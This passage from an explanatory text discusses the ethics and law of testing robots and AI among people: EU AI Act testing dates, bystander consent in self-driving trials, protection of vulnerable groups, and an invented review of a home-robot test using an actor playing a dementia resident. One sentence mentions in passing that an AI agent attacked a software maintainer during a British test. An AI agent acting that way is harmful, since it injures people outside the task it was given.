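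The dates are easy to confuse, because the testing rules apply before most of the duties they prepare for:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment is in force |
| 2 August 2026 | The rules on real-world testing and consent |
| 2 December 2027 | The main duties for AI in sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The main duties for high-risk AI in products, and matching rules for machinery |

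Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026) confirms the second date.

The Act has much the same gap as the American rule. It defines a "subject" as a person who participates in the test. Someone who merely walks past a delivery robot probably does not count, so the developer may not need their consent. However, a real-world testing plan must describe the test's area and the population concerned, which gives the authority a chance to ask about passers-by.

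### Are public-road trials experiments on the public?

Self-driving cars raise the problem of bystander consent on the largest scale. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety operator at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and had not agreed to take part in a test. Some ethicists consider such trials experiments on people, because the developer does not yet know how dangerous the car is, drives it among strangers to find out, and keeps most of the benefit.

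This argument mostly fails as a reading of American law, because the developer is studying the car rather than the people around it. The software maintainer whom an AI agent attacked during a British test was not the object of study either. The argument is stronger as a moral one, but if it requires everyone's consent, a single pedestrian could veto any trial, and the same reasoning would keep learner drivers off the road. Even the Common Rule lets a review board waive consent when the risk is minimal.

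Defenders reply that everyone who uses a street accepts some danger from other people's driving, and that legislatures decide how much on the public's behalf. Under Britain's code of practice for automated vehicle trials, a driver or operator, inside or outside the car, should be ready to take control, and organisers should publish a safety case and talk to local authorities and emergency services. The code is only guidance, whereas California requires a state permit and proof that the developer can pay $5 million in damages.

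But the public accepted only ordinary driving, and nobody knows at the start of a trial whether a new car is as safe as that. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, a developer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. It cannot have that evidence before the trial, but track results, a trained safety operator and data on minor collisions may together make a reasonable case that the added risk is small.

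The appeal to law also assumes that the people at risk have some say, but a local objection can count for little. Waymo, which was running a commercial service and not a trial, was free to turn down the Austin school district's request. Texas leaves the regulation of driverless cars to the state, and the children were too young to vote.

A public-road trial can be acceptable without individual consent, for much the same reasons that a board may waive consent in a study, but it should meet similar conditions. There should be evidence beforehand that the risk is close to that of ordinary traffic, someone independent who can stop the trial, and a public account of what went wrong. A permit that requires only insurance falls well short of this. Publishing incidents is the easiest of the three conditions to add, and without it voters cannot judge the risk their legislature accepted for them.

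### When protection leaves people out

Ethics rules require extra safeguards for people who may be easy to pressure. The Common Rule's examples include children, prisoners and people with impaired decision-making capacity. Its exemption for benign interventions covers only adults, so a robot test with a child normally needs a fuller review, a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement.

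When a group is left out of testing, the danger to its members moves from the test to the product. A robot never tested around children will first encounter one in a home, with no safety operator present. The pain limits for robot arms already come from healthy adults, and fall detectors tuned on young people did worse on elderly people. The Common Rule requires a fair selection of subjects, so a board can ask why a team has left a group out, as well as why it has included one.

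A disability does not by itself prevent someone from giving consent. An engineer who uses a wheelchair can agree to a test as well as any other adult, and a team that excludes wheelchair users "for their protection" has misread the rule. The European wording is easier to misread because Article 60 refers to people who are vulnerable "due to their age or disability", but it requires appropriate protection and does not require developers to exclude anyone.

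The team can also test whether the robot's software recognises children separately from how the robot behaves near them. Children can play in view of its cameras while its motors are disconnected, and a child-sized dummy can then replace them in the close-range tests. This still requires permission to film the children, but no child is within reach of a moving arm.

### Reviewing a test with a confused resident

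In an invented example, a university team with a federal grant proposes to test a home robot in a mock kitchen. The robot makes tea and carries it to the table. A 70-year-old actor plays a resident with dementia, who asks the robot the same question several times, takes the mug out of its gripper and tries to get past it to the door. The team plans 60 runs in one day, all with this actor, who will say after each run how safe it felt. Twenty people who look after a relative with dementia will watch and rate the robot. The team wants to tell them that the resident's dementia is real.

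The relatives and the actor are all research subjects and need consent forms. The actor is a subject only because of the questions about safety. Without those questions, the board might never have considered the actor, who is the person closest to the robot.

The board should refuse the deception. The main result is how the robot behaves, which does not depend on what the audience believes. The team can therefore tell relatives that the resident is acting, even though they may then judge the robot less strictly, as the team fears. The lie could also affect whether relatives agree to take part, since some would refuse to watch a confused person put at risk. The team may wait until afterwards to tell them which version of the software was running.

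The dangerous moment is when the actor takes the mug. By the separation formula used earlier, a slow arm should begin to stop when a quickly reaching hand is about 0.63 metres away, but this scene requires contact. The board should ask for an artificial hand with a force sensor to grab the mug instead. The actor can still perform the questions and the walk to the door, with the protective scanner on and the tea replaced by lukewarm water in a plastic mug.

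Sixty runs in a day would tire any 70-year-old, and using one actor for all of them would also give poor evidence. If results from the same person are as correlated as in the earlier examples (ρ = 0.1), 60 runs with one actor provide about as much information as nine independent runs. Six actors doing ten runs each provide as much as about 32. The actors should differ in height and in how they walk, and one might be someone who uses a walking frame in daily life.

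The acting may not resemble dementia. Actors may fall back on a caricature who wanders and repeats things, whereas a real resident might stand silently with one hand on the robot's arm. The team should pay experienced carers and people in the early stages of dementia to correct the script. Even then, the results will only describe how the robot responds to the script.

A company could run the original version of the test without asking an ethics board for approval. It would owe its employees a safe workplace and a freelance actor roughly what the contract promised. It could still pay an outside reviewer to read the plan, which would cost very little compared with the robot.

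If the team later moves the test to a real care home in the European Union, and the robot counts as high-risk AI, the national authority must approve or agree on the plan. Participating residents must consent. If a resident cannot consent, the team needs a legal representative's agreement and should still stop at any sign of reluctance. A member of staff must watch the door because residents who aren't participating may wander in. The board should approve the mock kitchen test with the changes above, but withhold approval for the care home until the grab has been tested a few hundred times with the artificial hand.
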